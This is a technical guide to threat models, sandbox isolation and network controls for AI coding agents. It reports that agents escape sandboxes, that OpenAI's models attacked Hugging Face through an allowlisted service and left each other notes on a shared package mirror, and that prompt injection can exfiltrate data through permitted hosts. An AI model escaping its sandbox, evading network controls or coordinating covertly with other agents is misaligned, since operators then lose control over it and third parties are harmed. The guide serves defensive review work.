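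Harm can also occur before the user approves anything, and a threat model that starts at approval would miss it. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project before it starts work there, but this protects them only if nothing in the project can take effect until they answer. Two flaws let a hostile project act before then. One let it run its own code, and the other let it send out data, including API keys. Anthropic has fixed both.

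### A capable model that works against the boundary

In its request for information, NIST divides the new risks of agents into three classes. Attackers may feed the model hostile data, either in training or in use. Someone may have put a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour that a chosen signal triggers. And a model nobody has tampered with may still threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, for example because its objectives are misaligned or because it games its specification, meeting the letter of a goal in a way nobody intended.

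Prompt injection is an attack through hostile data. A backdoored model is easiest to treat as a malicious component, so reviewers who list only packages and tools as possible malicious components should add the model. The class of uncompromised models includes both overeager agents, which misuse access they have, and models that treat the sandbox as an obstacle and try to get access they were never given. Qu and colleagues deliberately excluded violations of sandbox policy from their first study, so its percentages can't be used to estimate how often models attack their sandboxes.

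A model can act as an adversary without having a harmful goal. If it needs a file on another server to finish a task, and the network rules block that server, bypassing the rules is one way to finish. Like a hostile user, it already runs code inside the sandbox. It can read error messages, try different approaches, and use what it learned in training about published vulnerabilities.

There is good evidence that AI agents can carry out attacks. In March 2026 UK AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which measures whether agents can break out of containers with deliberately introduced weaknesses. Rashidi reports that capable models can find and exploit these weaknesses. Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite another UK AISI study, of models up to Claude Opus 4.6, in which the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps of an attack on a corporate network. Results improved as the models used more computation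 during the attempt, with no sign of levelling off.

A model that escapes a sandbox because an evaluator asked it to has only done its task, so evidence about motive has to come from elsewhere. In August 2025, UK AISI still discussed misaligned models attacking their sandboxes as something to prepare for. Five months later, NIST listed uncompromised models as a threat alongside prompt injection, without ranking the two. Since then, OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face. A reviewer who doesn't count the model itself as an adversary should now explain why, for example because the model is too weak to find a way out.

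### The three axes and the code T0.H2.N2

In UK AISI's sandboxing protocol, the tooling axis also covers whether the model can execute code. The host axis covers escape from the sandbox and compromise of the host system, and the network axis covers contact with any external system, not only the internet.

All three describe what evaluators put around a model, but none identifies an adversary. One evaluator might choose a form of isolation because an agent might accidentally damage a server, while another might choose the same isolation because they plan to ask a model to escape.

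Andronchik and Lokhmakov instead use the axes to name their whole threat model, "AISI T0.H2.N2". The letters match tooling, host and network, and the digits presumably stand for a level on each axis. But UK AISI's announcement of the protocol contains no such threat model. Andronchik and Lokhmakov added the single operator, the trusted infrastructure and the list of exclusions themselves.

The shorthand is understandable, because people usually choose a degree of isolation with some threat in mind, but a later reviewer cannot infer the threat from the isolation alone. From a record that contains only "T0.H2.N2", the reviewer cannot tell whether the original team considered other tenants, or whether they expected the untrusted code to come from a confused model or a determined one. The code is useful for recording the isolation, but the record should also state the assumed adversary explicitly.

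### What published exclusions hide

Every threat model has to leave something out, which does no harm if another review covers it. Exclusions become dangerous when readers accept a review's conclusion and forget what it left out. Four published documents leave out quite different things.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov exclude attacks between tenants, so their results are less useful to customers of a hosted service, who face that threat. E2B, for example, can run on a customer's own servers or in the company's cloud. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested products on their own server. They describe the choice of Firecracker version in E2B's cloud as opaque, and could not identify which version its customers use.

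These reviews also exclude side channels, which are leaks through the processor's physical behaviour. Side channels matter most when an adversary already runs code on the same processor. A third exclusion is the control plane, the software that creates, starts and deletes sandboxes. An attacker who takes it over may not need to break any isolation, because they can start a sandbox with weaker settings. A microVM that does very well in a review can therefore still be unsafe if strangers can reach the software that manages it.

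Attacks that use unpublished flaws are harder for a review to cover, since nobody can test for a flaw that nobody has found. But a skilled tenant or a capable model may look for such flaws. One of the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov review relies on an engine with no published vulnerabilities. They refuse to rank the product on that record because the engine has had neither public automated testing for flaws nor academic study, so the record may only mean that few people have looked.

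NVIDIA leaves out inaccurate or manipulated output, which it considers the user's responsibility. This limit makes sense because its red team is writing about what an agent does while it runs, but the purpose of a coding agent is to produce output. An attacker who cannot get data out of the sandbox may still manipulate the agent into writing a subtle flaw into its code, which the user then takes out of the sandbox. Agents also write insecure code when no attacker is involved. In a benchmark of 105 programming tasks that Rashidi describes, the best combination of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time. NVIDIA warns that people who must approve many actions start approving them without reading, and there is little reason to expect them to inspect the finished code more closely.

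NIST's request excludes ordinary software flaws, such as errors in memory management or identity checks, and people who use agents to carry out cyberattacks. These limits are sensible for NIST's purpose, which was to gather information on what is new about agents. But sandboxes consist of ordinary software, and an adversary may well escape one through an ordinary flaw. A company that adopted NIST's three classes as its whole threat model would also leave out the customer who rents a sandbox to attack somebody else.

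Pwn2Own, a contest that pays researchers for demonstrating previously unknown flaws, has another set of exclusions. The 2026 contest in Berlin had a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor as targets. Under the rules Rashidi quotes, contestants had to exploit a vulnerability in the agent through something they controlled, such as a web page or repository, while the agent did a common task. Jailbreaks, which talk a model out of its own restrictions, did not count unless they crossed a security boundary. The rules also excluded any attack that needed "unsafe or permission-less modes". Contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three products.

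A contest needs such rules so that the organisers can quickly judge whether an entry succeeded and the vendor can fix the flaw it reveals. But the rules exclude many threats that matter to a reviewer. If planted text persuades an agent to delete files it is allowed to delete, the attack may cross no boundary and win no prize, even though the files are lost. Harm from an overeager agent would not qualify either, because no contestant caused it.

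The exclusion of permission-less modes probably hides the most, because users have strong reasons to choose them. Rashidi cites a review of 290 public misuse reports, which found that agent software often forces users to choose between giving it unrestricted access to their files and answering constant requests for approval. Constant requests are impractical for someone who wants an agent to work overnight. Qu and colleagues disabled the permission gate for their tests, so their 27.7% figure for Claude Code and the contest's results for the same product come from different configurations. The contest excluded the configuration that a team would use to run Claude Code unattended.

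## How well is the agent's code separated from the machine?

An agent that works without permission prompts depends on its sandbox to keep its code away from the host. To open a file, start another program or send data, code has to make a system call to the kernel, and Linux offers roughly 340 kinds. Each one runs code in a kernel of tens of millions of lines, any of which may contain a mistake, as an engineer explains in shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). The three main sandbox designs differ in which kernel handles the agent's calls, and therefore in what has to fail before an attacker can reach the host.

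### Following one system call

When an agent's script opens a file inside a container, the system call goes to the host's kernel, usually after passing a filter. The kernel looks for the file in the container's own view of the file system, which Linux creates with namespaces, and returns the result. Because the same kernel maintains the namespaces and handles the script's calls, a flaw in how it handles a single permitted call may be enough to expose the host.

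Containment can also fail because of a flaw in the runtime, the program that sets up the container, rather than in the kernel. The usual runtime is runc, and shayon.dev lists four such flaws in it from 2024 and 2025. They let code in a container reach protected parts of the host's file system.

gVisor's userspace kernel, the Sentry, intercepts the script's call. It has its own versions of around 200 system calls, written in Go, a language that prevents many memory errors. It handles some requests itself, such as those about files that exist only inside the sandbox. It cannot open files on the host, so it passes those requests to a separate process, the Gofer. The Sentry also makes system calls to the host's kernel, but according to gVisor's documentation, the agent's code cannot directly control which ones.

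An attacker has to take over gVisor's Sentry and then get from there to the host, while Linux confines the Sentry with a filter and namespaces. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* calls this a two-layer sandbox, and its *Security Model* says the purpose is to add protection against flaws in the Linux kernel. An attack written for Linux's version of a system call usually fails under gVisor because different code handles the call. gVisor does not automatically separate jobs that run inside the same sandbox, so an operator who puts two agents in one sandbox needs further controls between them.

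In a microVM, the script's call goes to a guest kernel that serves only this sandbox. If the file is on the virtual disk, the guest kernel works out which disk blocks it needs and requests them from a virtual device. The processor then switches from the guest to the hypervisor, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines. The hypervisor passes the request to a virtual machine monitor, such as Firecracker, which is an ordinary host process that imitates the disk. The host handles only simple requests for blocks of data, while the guest does the complicated work of finding and opening files.

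If the script takes over the guest kernel, the attacker controls the whole virtual machine, but the processor still prevents access to the host's memory. The attacker needs a flaw in the monitor, the hypervisor or the processor to escape the virtual machine. An attacker who takes over the monitor may still be restricted by a filter on the monitor's system calls.

Docker's *Isolation layers* describes Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs each agent in a microVM. The agent can use administrator rights inside the microVM because Docker relies on the hypervisor, not on user accounts in the guest, to protect the host. Agents often need to build and run containers, but an agent with access to the host's Docker engine could take full control of the user's environment, so Docker gives each microVM a separate engine.

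| Design | Which kernel answers the agent's calls | What must fail before the host is exposed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's | The host's kernel, in a call the container may make; or the runtime | Little overhead, but the largest shared surface |
| Userspace kernel | gVisor's Sentry, a process on the host | The Sentry, and then the restrictions around it | Slower system calls, most noticeable in work with many files; some programs do not run |
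| MicroVM | The guest's own | The monitor, the hypervisor or the processor, usually after the guest kernel | More memory and a longer start for each sandbox |

Some products sold as sandboxes use none of these designs. On a developer's laptop, the coding agent Cursor relies on the operating system's access rules, using Seatbelt on macOS and seccomp and Landlock on Linux. The agent can write only in the project folder. These restrictions reduced interruptions by roughly 40% compared with asking about every command. The host's kernel still handles every call, so shayon.dev describes such rules as protection against a careless or confused agent. An attacker who already runs code on the machine might get past them.

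Programs compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format, make no system calls. They can call only the functions that the host has deliberately supplied, so an attacker has to find a flaw in the runtime that executes them. Python and many of its libraries now run in WebAssembly, but a coding agent may need any program that a Linux developer uses, and not all of those do.

### Filters and dropped privileges

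A filter can refuse system calls that the agent's work does not need. Docker's default filter blocks around 40 to 50 of the roughly 340 calls, including some dangerous ones. The host's kernel still carries out the other 300 or so, and a flaw in any of them remains a danger.

A system-call filter can be much stricter in gVisor or a microVM because it applies to the Sentry or the virtual machine monitor, whose system calls the developers know in advance, rather than to whatever programs the agent runs. The filter is mainly useful after an attacker has taken over that process, because it limits the system calls the attacker can then make to the host's kernel.

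Separation also depends on the privileges of the agent's processes. Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account, into about 40 capabilities, which an operator can remove individually. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, runs its tests on a platform named Hawk, which has two isolation levels. METR's *Isolation Levels* explains that the stricter level removes all capabilities from the agent's containers and then gives root six of them back, which let it, for example, change the ownership of files or stop another user's process. Hawk also prevents programs from gaining privileges they did not start with. METR still allows root by default because most evaluation tasks would fail without it.

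Privileged mode turns off the container's filter, restores all capabilities and opens the host's devices to the container. Developers sometimes switch it on to get the one capability they need to build a second sandbox inside the container. According to shayon.dev, the result may be weaker than an ordinary container with no second sandbox. A reviewer who finds privileged mode should ask which capability the task needs and whether the operator can grant only that one.

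### Limits on processor, memory, disk and time

Linux can limit how much processor time, memory and disk activity a group of processes uses, and how many processes it may start. These limits stop a runaway agent from disabling the host or depriving other processes of resources. They don't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the kernel, because they don't restrict which system calls a process can make.

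Some of METR's evaluations run in Nitro Sandboxes, small virtual machines on Amazon's Nitro hypervisor. Each container gets a fixed amount of processor time and memory, which it cannot exceed even briefly. If a task requests neither, it usually gets 2 GiB of memory and half a processor. The disk is 10 GiB unless the task requests a different size. When the disk is full, programs receive an error, but the sandbox keeps running.

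Other limits end the run when a task exceeds them. METR also offers microVMs based on Kata Containers, whose memory limit covers both the guest's memory and the memory the host uses to speed up the guest's disk. A task that writes heavily to disk can therefore exceed the limit even if its own programs use little memory, and the host then terminates the whole virtual machine. METR also ends a Kata virtual machine after about 8 GiB of data has moved in and out, because the platform records all the traffic. A reviewer needs to know about these side effects, because otherwise someone may later raise a limit to keep a task from failing without asking what the limit was for.

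A limit on the number of processes is easy to overlook. Andronchik and Lokhmakov compared five products and found a default limit only in gVisor's set-up, where it was 76,946 processes. Daytona, the one that uses ordinary containers, let users set quotas for processor time, memory and storage, but not for the number of processes.

A sandbox needs a separate time limit because an agent can run for days without exceeding its other limits. A time limit also reduces how many times a hostile agent can try again. The sandbox must also shut down promptly. METR allows at most 30 seconds, because a task that could delay its own removal could occupy a machine indefinitely.

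### Five products on one server

Andronchik and Lokhmakov's preprint of May 2026 compares these designs in the most detail. They installed five products on one physical server with a fixed version of Linux, created each sandbox with its default settings, and assumed a single operator. E2B, arrakis and microsandbox use microVMs with different monitors, Daytona uses containers, and gVisor was tested as a product in its own right.

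Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran two tasks 100 times each in every sandbox. The light task printed text, and the heavier one loaded Python's data-analysis libraries. They recorded how many different kinds of system call the sandbox's runtime made to the host's kernel, and read the runtime's filter to see how many kinds it allowed. They then checked 14 kernel functions and devices that past attacks have used, and ran 28 probes for facts about the host that a sandbox should hide.

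| Product and design | Kinds of host call, light / heavy task | Most kinds the filter allows | Risky functions reachable, of 14 | Host facts revealed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis: microVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | 5 / 8 | Not measured | 12 | 1 |
| E2B: microVM (Firecracker) | 13 / 13 | 55 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox: microVM (libkrun) | 22 / 25 | No filter | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor: userspace kernel | 33 / 41 | 84 | 5 | 2 |
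| Daytona: container (runc) | 57 / 62 | No filter | 11 | 10 |

Under the light task, Firecracker made 13 kinds of call, gVisor 33 and runc 57. The microVMs had the lowest counts, and the heavier task changed those counts little, because their guest kernels handled most operations without involving the host.

However, these counts are for harmless programs. An attacker who takes over the runtime can make any call that its filter permits, so the number of kinds of call permitted is a better guide to the worst case. Firecracker's filter permitted 55 kinds and gVisor's 84. The microsandbox runtime made only 22 kinds of call under the light task, but it had no filter and ran with all of root's capabilities, so an attacker who took it over could have tried every call that the host's kernel offers.

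Linux applies filters to individual threads, the parallel strands of work within a process, so a reviewer also has to check more than the main thread. The main thread of arrakis had no filter, and someone who checked only that thread would have recorded the product as unfiltered. The other 32 threads did have filters, including those that imitate the virtual devices and therefore handle data from the guest.

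The designs differed clearly in which facts about the host they revealed when probed. Code in Daytona's containers could read the processor model, the kernel version, which an attacker can use to look up known flaws, and the disks' serial numbers, which an attacker can use to recognise the same machine later. gVisor revealed the host's total memory and hardware product name, and arrakis revealed the processor model. Revealing one fact rather than two does not make arrakis better isolated than gVisor. arrakis passes on the processor model because of a default setting that an operator can change, while gVisor's developers have not yet written imitations of the two files that hold the facts it revealed.

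### Why reachable does not mean exploitable

The count of risky functions is the easiest of these results to misread. A function counted as reachable if a request from inside the sandbox reached the kernel code that handles it. A successful attack also needs an unfixed flaw in that code and a way past the remaining restrictions. If a kernel has every known fix, an attacker might reach all 14 functions and still have no published flaw to exploit. The count is useful mainly for deciding what to switch off, because a function nobody can reach does no harm if someone later finds a flaw in it.

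The risk from a reachable kernel function also depends on whether it belongs to the host's kernel or the guest's. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran their probes inside the sandbox, so their counts don't separate the two. In Daytona, a reachable function belongs to the host's kernel. In a microVM, most belong to the guest's kernel, and an attacker who exploits one gains control of the guest but still has to get past the hypervisor. The 12 reachable functions in arrakis, which uses a microVM, therefore do not make it weaker than Daytona, which has 11.

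The preprint doesn't draw this distinction consistently. It attributes E2B's low count of 7 to Firecracker's strict filter, but that filter restricts Firecracker's own requests to the host. The agent's system calls stop at the guest's kernel, so E2B's guest configuration is a more likely explanation. A reviewer can safely compare the counts within one design, but should be careful about ranking all five products by them.

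One of the 12 in arrakis is a device that lets programs in the sandbox create their own virtual machines. It deserves particular concern because it gives those programs access to more of the host's virtualization code. Andronchik and Lokhmakov confirmed with a few harmless queries that the device was live, but tested it no further. They could not tell whether the developers of arrakis had intended to make it available.

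METR warns its users about a similar mistake, in which a simple checking script may report that gVisor is weaker than an ordinary container. This can happen because some sensitive interfaces that an ordinary container blocks appear to be open inside gVisor. These interfaces are imitations, and using them does not affect the host. METR therefore tells evaluators who test for escapes to judge by whether the model reached the host. The same advice applies to the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy's self-test program and to any other tool that examines a sandbox only from within.

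### When settings and updates outweigh the design

Daytona starts its containers in privileged mode, a setting fixed in its source code, so its results do not represent containers in general. Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for seven Linux hardening measures, and an operator could not add five without changing Daytona's code, four of those because of privileged mode. An ordinary container would still have shared the host's kernel, but it would at least have had Docker's default filter. The study did not measure how much better an ordinary container would have done.

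Operators of the microVM products could add every measure that applied to the test machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov base this finding mostly on reading source code. They did not test whether the products still worked with the measures added, and they suspect that some of them would stop a microVM from starting.

Configuration mistakes are also the easiest weaknesses for AI agents to exploit. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* reports that models asked to break out of containers with common misconfigurations could do so reliably, and did better with a larger computing budget. They solved none of the hardest scenarios in the benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, but the benchmark dates from March 2026 and tested earlier models, so current models may be able to solve some of them.

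METR guards against the worst settings by checking every container when its cluster of shared machines accepts it. The cluster refuses privileged containers at both isolation levels, even if a task's own code requests one directly. METR also runs checks earlier, in the program that starts the evaluation, but it assumes hostile task code could bypass these and uses them only to give users clearer error messages.

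Updates made as much difference in the study as settings, since a fix only helps if it gets into the product that people run. During the two years the study covers, the developers of Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc released fixes the day they announced the flaws. gVisor's developers released fixes well before announcing the flaws. For the four gVisor flaws announced since 2023, the fix had already been available for 165 to 458 days.

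| Product | How current its isolation software was in late May 2026 |
|---|---|
| gVisor | No lag, because users take each new release directly |
| Daytona | Current, through regular Docker updates |
| microsandbox | An update every one to three months |
| E2B, on a customer's own servers | The same Firecracker version for 399 days; one serious flaw unfixed for at least 44 |
| arrakis | The same Cloud Hypervisor version for more than 471 days; two serious flaws unfixed, one for at least 90 |

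The 471 days for arrakis are the time since it last changed its version of Cloud Hypervisor, not the time a known flaw stayed open. In that period, Cloud Hypervisor's developers published 12 releases, two of which fixed serious flaws. E2B's 399 days are also the time since a version change, while the figures of 44 and 90 days are how long known flaws had stayed unfixed. The developers may have updated any of these products since May, so a reviewer should check the installed version and ask who is responsible for updating it.

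These results do not follow the ranking of sandboxes by isolation design. An attacker looking for published flaws in isolation software would have found at least one in arrakis, a microVM, but none of the counted runc flaws in Daytona's default installation. An attacker with a new Linux kernel flaw, however, would have found Daytona much easier to escape than arrakis. The kernel also had about 3,500 published flaws in two years, compared with 11 for all five isolation engines together. Most of the kernel flaws would not help an attacker escape, but a container exposes the host to any that ordinary code can trigger, while gVisor blocks access to most of them.

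A sandbox with a small attack surface can still have flaws in the code that remains exposed. Firecracker had the strictest filter in the study, yet in 2026 its developers published two flaws in its own software that could help code escape to the host. Nobody has published a complete attack using either. Cloud Hypervisor's first such flaw followed in May. All four of runc's published flaws in the period were of this kind, and none of gVisor's three were.

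Such counts partly reflect how hard people have looked. One way to look is fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of unusual inputs to the software and watches for failures. Only gVisor and the Linux kernel had continuous fuzzing whose results the public could inspect. Cloud Hypervisor had 18 fuzzing programs, but its automated checks compiled them without running them. One covered the component that contained the serious flaw of May 2026, which an outside auditor found by hand. Firecracker's public code contained no fuzzing programs. Amazon, which develops Firecracker, probably fuzzes it internally, but a reviewer can't verify that.

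None of these five products combined the hardware boundary of a microVM with continuous public fuzzing. The study supports choosing gVisor for its narrow interface and its testing, or a microVM for its hardware boundary. Either way, the operator has to keep the product up to date and leave its protections on.

### METR's runtimes and the GPU exception

METR offers its evaluators all three designs on the same platform. The default is usually an ordinary container. Evaluators who ask for strict isolation get a Nitro Sandbox if the operator has set up that option, and gVisor otherwise. Evaluators can also request a Kata microVM by name.

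METR always rejects Inspect's "local" environment type, in which an agent's commands would run with access to the evaluation program's own files and credentials. If strict isolation is impossible for a task, the platform does not start it and reports which setting is responsible. Some tasks that cannot use a Nitro Sandbox, such as those that need an additional storage volume, run on gVisor instead, so a reviewer has to check the log to learn which one a particular run used.

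The stronger runtimes also break some software. Nitro Sandboxes lack a Linux feature that programs use to build their own sandboxes. The Chromium browser has such a sandbox and won't start unless the user turns that sandbox off, which would leave the browser less protected against a hostile web page. METR advises running tasks that need the feature on gVisor, where it works. Neither Nitro Sandboxes in their normal configuration nor Kata can run older 32-bit programs.

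Kata can also be slow. In most configurations it makes each new program wait until the platform has recorded its start. METR measured about 35 programs a second for a script that started them one after another, compared with about 410 without the recording. The delay disappeared when 64 such scripts ran at once. An evaluator whose task consists of many small commands may choose a weaker runtime for speed, and reviewers should state in advance whether that is acceptable.

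None of METR's hardened runtimes can give a sandbox access to a GPU, the type of processor that trains and runs AI models. With strict isolation, the platform refuses tasks that need one unless the evaluator explicitly allows a GPU. The container that uses the GPU then runs as an ordinary container on the machine's own kernel, but it keeps the other strict controls, and the sandbox's remaining containers keep their hardened runtime. The six capabilities that METR leaves to root matter more in the GPU container because they give power over the machine's kernel, which other evaluations may be using. Under gVisor or in a microVM, they apply to a kernel that belongs to the sandbox.

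This gap comes from METR's choice of runtimes, not from virtualization itself. Firecracker's developers left out direct GPU access to keep the software small, but shayon.dev notes that Cloud Hypervisor and the older virtual machine software QEMU both support it. Another operator may be able to run GPU tasks in a virtual machine, but this would expose more complicated software to the guest.

Where that is not an option, METR recommends compensating with other controls if the task also runs untrusted code. The evaluator can cut off internet access, monitor the run more closely, require human approval of actions, or use dedicated machines. None of these controls replaces the missing kernel boundary. Without internet access, the agent has fewer ways to fetch attack tools or send data out. Monitoring and approval give a person a chance to stop an escape attempt if they recognise it. A dedicated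 machine does not make an escape less likely, but an agent that escapes will not find other teams' evaluations on it.

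## What can the agent reach over the network?

An agent with a network connection can do harm without escaping from its sandbox. It can send out data, such as source code or an API key. It can also act on other systems, for example by attacking a server or deleting database records. The connection can also let an outsider in. NVIDIA considers remote access the most obvious network threat, since an attacker who gets the agent to connect to their computer can then explore the agent's machine directly.

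Reviewers who worry about data leaks judge each destination by who could read the data sent there. They would consider a public file-sharing site dangerous and a company-run server harmless, because data sent to that server stays within the company. Reviewers who worry about the agent's actions need to ask what each destination can do. For them, the company's server may be the most dangerous entry on the allowlist, because it can often reach internal systems or the internet, and an agent that takes it over can reach them too.

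GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that companies drew up most of their allowlists with only the first worry in mind. GitLab, which makes tools for software developers, published this after OpenAI's models used a service on their allowlist to reach the internet and attack Hugging Face. Companies can also make the opposite mistake. A small documentation site may offer nothing worth taking over, but its owner receives every request, including anything the agent wrote into the web address.

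### No network

The strictest rule is to give the sandbox no connection to the outside, but a sandbox without internet access can still have a network. On METR's platform Hawk, a sandbox starts without internet access but can still contact the cluster's name server and the other containers in the same task, according to METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation*. One of those containers might hold the hidden tests or a reference solution. METR advises putting such material in a container with networking switched off. The harness can still reach that container because its commands take a different route.

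Reviewers easily forget that programs on a cloud machine can also reach an internal metadata address. It returns information about the machine, which may include temporary credentials for the company's cloud account. METR blocks this address and the private network around the cluster for every sandbox, including those with internet access.

Name lookups need a separate rule. Before a program connects to a named server, it sends the name to a name server to get the address, and the name server may forward the query to a server run by the domain's owner. The program can therefore send data out in the name it looks up, even if it never connects. NVIDIA recommends restricting lookups to designated, trusted name servers, but this helps only if those servers don't forward every query. METR's default sandboxes cannot look up outside names. On the two more restrictive networks for its Kata microVMs,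 the host machine answers lookups with placeholder addresses, so the sandbox never receives a real one.

Operators can also separate the work that needs the internet from the work that doesn't. Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* suggests starting a sandbox with internet access, fetching the necessary data, and closing the connection before any untrusted code runs. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a similar setup for the coding agent Codex in the cloud, where the user's setup scripts run with full internet access and the agent then works offline by default. Closing the connection protects against what the agent does later, but not against a malicious package that runs its own code during installation, while the connection is still open.

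### Named hosts through a proxy

Many agents need to reach a few outside hosts. The sandbox usually has no direct network connection, only a single route to an outside proxy that checks each request against an allowlist. A program that ignores the proxy setting therefore can't connect to any outside host.

A reviewer has to check that both the domain rules and the proxy that enforces them are on. In Codex on a user's own machine, network access and the proxy have separate settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, if the user turns on network access but leaves the proxy off, commands can contact anything, whatever the domain list contains, and if the user turns on only the proxy, the network stays off.

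Even a proxy that programs in the sandbox cannot bypass may fail to detect where their traffic is going. The one in Anthropic's sandbox runtime relies by default on the host name that the program supplies, and does not decrypt the traffic. Code in the sandbox may therefore be able to name a permitted host and reach a different one through infrastructure that many sites share, a technique called domain fronting. Docker warns of the same weakness in its own product. To close this gap, the proxy has to decrypt each request, inspect it and encrypt it again, which works only if programs in the sandbox accept the proxy's certificate.

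METR's own proxy does decrypt requests to named hosts, so it can also limit what a request does. By default it accepts only three types of request, all meant for reading, with at most one byte of content. It makes an exception for three large code-hosting sites, so that an agent can copy a repository from them but not upload changes. These limits prevent ordinary uploads, but an agent can still put data into a web address or a header, and some sites make changes in response to requests meant only for reading.

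An attacker can also steal data through a trusted site, because anyone can have an account there. PromptArmor, a security company, describes a prompt injection that contains the attacker's API key or login cookie. The agent uses that credential to upload files to the attacker's account on a permitted site. PromptArmor demonstrated this with Anthropic's Claude Cowork, where the permitted destination was Anthropic's API. A list of permitted host names can't prevent the theft, because the agent contacts a host that the reviewer approved.

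Preset lists make this more likely. The "Common dependencies" list that OpenAI offers for Codex contains about 70 domains, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. PromptArmor rates the risk of using it as high, compared with medium for a list that the user writes from scratch. Docker's *Policies* describes a "Locked Down" preset that permits nothing until the user adds it, and a "Balanced" preset that permits AI providers, package managers, code hosts and container registries. The Balanced preset therefore includes the kind of destination that PromptArmor's attack used. A reviewer should delete any preset entries that the task does not need.

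A permitted name can also point to an address inside the company's network. OpenAI's Codex looks up each name and refuses it if the address is private, even when the name is on the allowlist. But the domain's owner can change the address between this check and the connection. OpenAI says the check reduces the risk without removing it, and recommends further controls at a lower level for anyone whose threat model includes hostile name servers. METR's proxy makes the outside connection itself and refuses to connect to any private address or to the metadata address, whatever name was requested.

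Some operators prefer to have a person approve connections. NVIDIA would require this for each new connection, with a narrow allowlist to reduce the number of prompts and a company-wide blocklist that users cannot override. It rejects the common option of approving a destination permanently. That is stricter than most developers will want, but a permanent approval in effect adds the destination to the allowlist without review.

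### The open internet

With unrestricted internet access, an agent can send data anywhere and attack any public system, but internal systems can still be closed to it. On Hawk, for example, when an evaluator gives an agent full internet access, the agent still cannot reach the cluster's controls, the cluster's machines or other evaluations.

The operator also loses information when a sandbox has full internet access. In most of METR's configurations, such a sandbox no longer uses the proxy, so there is no log of its requests and no limit on their type. One configuration for Nitro Sandboxes keeps a proxy, but it records only the host, the port and the amount of data. The whole installation shares one public address for outgoing traffic, so a site that an agent attacks can trace the attack to the operator but not to a particular run.

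Reviewers should find out who can give the agent internet access. At METR's strict isolation level, only the person who configures the evaluation can. If they allow none, the platform refuses to start a task whose definition includes it. If they list specific hosts, their list replaces the task's own. At the standard level, the task's definition sets the access, so its author can give the agent the whole internet. The access also applies to every container in the sandbox except those with networking switched off. METR does not yet test automatically whether an agent could get out, and tells users to read the generated network rules before a sensitive run.

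### A package mirror as the only exit

A sandbox can be restricted to contacting only a package mirror, an internal server that supplies software packages, so that the agent can get packages without its own internet connection. When the agent requests a package, the mirror returns its stored copy if it has one. Otherwise, it downloads the package from a public registry, stores it and sends it to the agent. OpenAI used this design in its research environment to reduce direct contact with outside servers and make installations more reliable.

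Even if the agent can reach only the company's mirror, data may still leave, because the mirror accepts requests from the agent and has an internet connection. If a flaw lets the agent choose which address the mirror contacts, the agent can use that connection as its own. An agent that gains administrator rights over the mirror may be able to do the same by changing the mirror's settings.

The mirror can also connect runs that are supposed to be separate. In OpenAI's environment, many workloads used the same credential for the mirror, so agents could leave notes for one another on it without exploiting a software flaw, and they did. Even perfect isolation between the sandboxes would not have prevented this, because the agents could still communicate through the mirror.

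A review of the sandbox therefore has to include a review of the mirror.

| Question about the mirror | Why it matters | Limit that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Which software does it run, and who updates it? | The agent can attack any flaw in it, including one that nobody has published | Protect and test the mirror as if it faced the internet |
| Which functions can the agent call? | Administrative functions can turn permission to download into control of the mirror | Block every function that a download does not need |
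| What can the mirror itself contact? | An agent that controls the mirror gets the same connections | Permit only the registries it serves, with a firewall outside the mirror |
| Do runs share its storage or credentials? | Agents can exchange messages and files, and one run can affect the next | Give each run its own credential, without permission to write |
| Who would notice misuse? | Requests to an approved service look legitimate | Raise an alarm at administrative calls, long connections, large outgoing transfers and repeated requests for missing packages |

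Most of these limits come from GitLab, which says monitoring is easier here than elsewhere because a mirror's normal traffic varies so little. The limit on the mirror's own connections matters most, because it doesn't require anyone to know about the flaw in advance. In early July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions that agents had abused, but within days agents reached the internet through the mirror by another route. If a firewall had let the mirror contact only its registries, the agents could have reached far fewer places.

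A package mirror would not have completely blocked the way out of the sandbox. When a mirror requests a missing package from a public registry, it also sends the name the agent typed, and anyone can publish packages on most public registries. The operator can go further by filling the mirror beforehand and giving it no outside connection, but then someone has to add each missing package by hand.

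OpenAI now prohibits high-risk workloads from accessing the internet directly or through another system. If a task needs web content, the workload may use only a service that supplies cached copies. OpenAI is also adding two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster, so that one still blocks access if the other fails. These changes are sensible, but the cache is another shared service, and a reviewer should ask the same questions about it as about the mirror.

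An operator can also leave the mirror out. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told the technology news site The Stack that the agents' access to a caching proxy was "entirely unnecessary". OpenAI's environment served many kinds of work, some of which needed packages. But Keirstead's objection is a good test for any allowlist, because an entry that one task needs should not be available to every task in the same environment.

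### Tools that run at the model's provider

A model's provider may run tools such as web search, code execution or connections to remote MCP servers on its own machines, outside the sandbox and its proxy. The harness sends a request to the model, and the provider runs the tool and returns the result with the model's answer. The agent can therefore search the web even if its sandbox has no network access. If a tool fetches any address the model writes, the agent can also use it to send data out.

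METR tells evaluators to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access, and to leave these tools off in high-risk evaluations unless the evaluation is about them. Its platform can also enforce this, because all requests to the models go through METR's own gateway. The gateway can reject any request that uses the provider's web search or web fetching, or that gives the provider's code execution network access. It also rejects requests that contain types of content it does not recognise, or that refer to an image or file by its web address, since the provider would have to fetch it. Files sent within the request still work.

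The error message includes the rejected item but not the setting that would permit it. METR left out the setting because the model under evaluation may receive the message.

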